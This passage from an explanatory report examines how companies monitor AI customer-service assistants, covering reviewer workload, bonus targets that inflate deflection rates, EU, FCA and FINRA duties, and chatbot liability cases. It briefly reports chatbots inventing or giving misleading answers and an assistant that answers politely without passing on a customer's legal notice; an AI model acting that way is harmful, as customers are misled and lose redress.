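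Reviewers are more tempted to accept the label when they are short of time. Two reviewers working eight hours each could properly read 320 of the retailer's 800 flagged conversations a day, or spend 72 seconds on each of the 800. It would be better to read a random sample of the queue carefully and report the rest as unread. The team could also add a few conversations with known faults to measure how many its reviewers miss.

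Live supervision has similar limits. Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba added algorithms to monitor its AI's chats partly because supervisors couldn't follow them all. In South Yorkshire, surgeries needed someone to read Emma's output, report errors and check the changes. Healthwatch Doncaster considers this realistically a full-time job. At surgeries that hadn't assigned anyone to do it, patients were still struggling six months later.

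### Targets that distort the records

A target can make the data misleading even if every log entry is accurate. Suppose the retailer pays its support team a bonus for reducing transfers to people. The team could improve the assistant, or it could require customers to ask for a person twice. If requiring a second request prevented 200 of the day's 600 transfers, the deflection rate would rise from 94% to 96% without any improvement in the assistant.

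Transferring 200 fewer customers a day would save $1,200 in staffing, at $6 a transfer. But if 120 of those customers needed a person, and each unsolved problem cost $30, the company would lose $3,600, for a net loss of $2,400 a day. Nearly every figure on the team's dashboard could still improve, because the queue would also be shorter and ratings might rise if the angriest customers left before the survey.

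Emma has a similar setting. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that each surgery can choose how many times a caller must ask before reaching a person. There is no sign that surgeries used it to meet a target, and some settings had not been changed since installation. Still, the figures could mislead in the same way. When patients who couldn't use Emma came to the building instead, the phone line got quieter and the front desk got busier, so a manager who looked only at the phone line would have seen an improvement.

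The retailer could reduce the temptation by tying the bonus to problems solved in a random sample of conversations, checking for repeat contacts by phone, email and in person. Someone outside the team should choose and read the sample. The retailer should also record every change to the transfer settings, so that it can check whether a change might explain a sudden rise in deflection.

### Which duties to monitor apply

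The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight and monitoring only for systems it classes as high-risk. Both the company using such a system and, after sale, its supplier must monitor it. A system that judges whether a person can have a loan is generally high-risk, but one that answers questions about parcels and refunds is not. For ordinary customer-service assistants, the main requirement is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

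Monitoring software may face stricter rules than the chatbot it monitors. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that infer emotions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice. Software that detects frustration in callers' voices could therefore count as high-risk, while software that reads only typed messages would not.

Financial companies have broader duties. The Consumer Duty, set by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires firms to monitor whether retail customers get good outcomes, check whether some groups do worse, and act on the results. This applies whether a person or a chatbot provides the support. In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, applies its existing rules on supervision and communications to generative AI. A firm that checked only its deflection rate would struggle to show that it met either standard.

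Much of the pressure on other companies comes from liability. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invented. Australia's consumer regulator has warned that misleading AI answers can lead to enforcement action and large penalties, according to Inside Retail.

Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that a wrong answer may require a company to investigate, find other affected customers and repair the harm, even if the chatbot had no authority to change the contract. Customers may also use a chat to dispute a charge or give a legal notice. If the assistant answers politely but doesn't pass the message on, the company could miss a legal deadline even if nothing the assistant said was false. A monitor therefore has to check what customers submit as well as what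 the assistant tells them.

### How human-only support compares

Most conversations with human agents also go unreviewed. Companies that sell monitoring software commonly say that traditional quality teams review 1% to 3% of calls. These companies have a reason to stress how low the figure is, but it is believable because reading even 2% of the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations would take ten hours a day.

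Suppose 100 employees handled those conversations, and each gave the wrong refund deadline in one of every 500. Reviewers who read 2% would check two conversations per employee each day, so they would need an average of 250 working days to find the mistake in any one employee's work. Across the whole team they would find one every two or three days, but they might well treat each as a personal slip and never look for the old article that caused them all.

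Customers also often give no feedback after talking to people. Human workers handled nearly all the chats in the Alibaba study, yet most chats went unrated and more than two in five led to a retrial. Moffatt also spoke to an Air Canada employee by phone on the day of his chat. The employee told him roughly what the reduced fare would be, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal had no evidence that they discussed whether he could apply for it after traveling.

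An assistant leaves a searchable record, so the retailer can find the customers the assistant misled. Finding every customer to whom an employee had given the wrong date by phone would be much harder. But one bad release can mislead customers in thousands of conversations at once, while one employee's misunderstanding affects only the people she serves.

The surgeries in South Yorkshire also had problems before Emma. At one, patients complained most often that they couldn't get through by phone, and another couldn't recruit enough receptionists. Some patients, especially younger ones, prefer the new system. Healthwatch Doncaster found little evidence of savings, since one manager could have employed a full-time person for the same money. But patients can be served as badly when nobody answers their call as when Emma misunderstands them, and an unanswered call leaves no record of what they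 needed.
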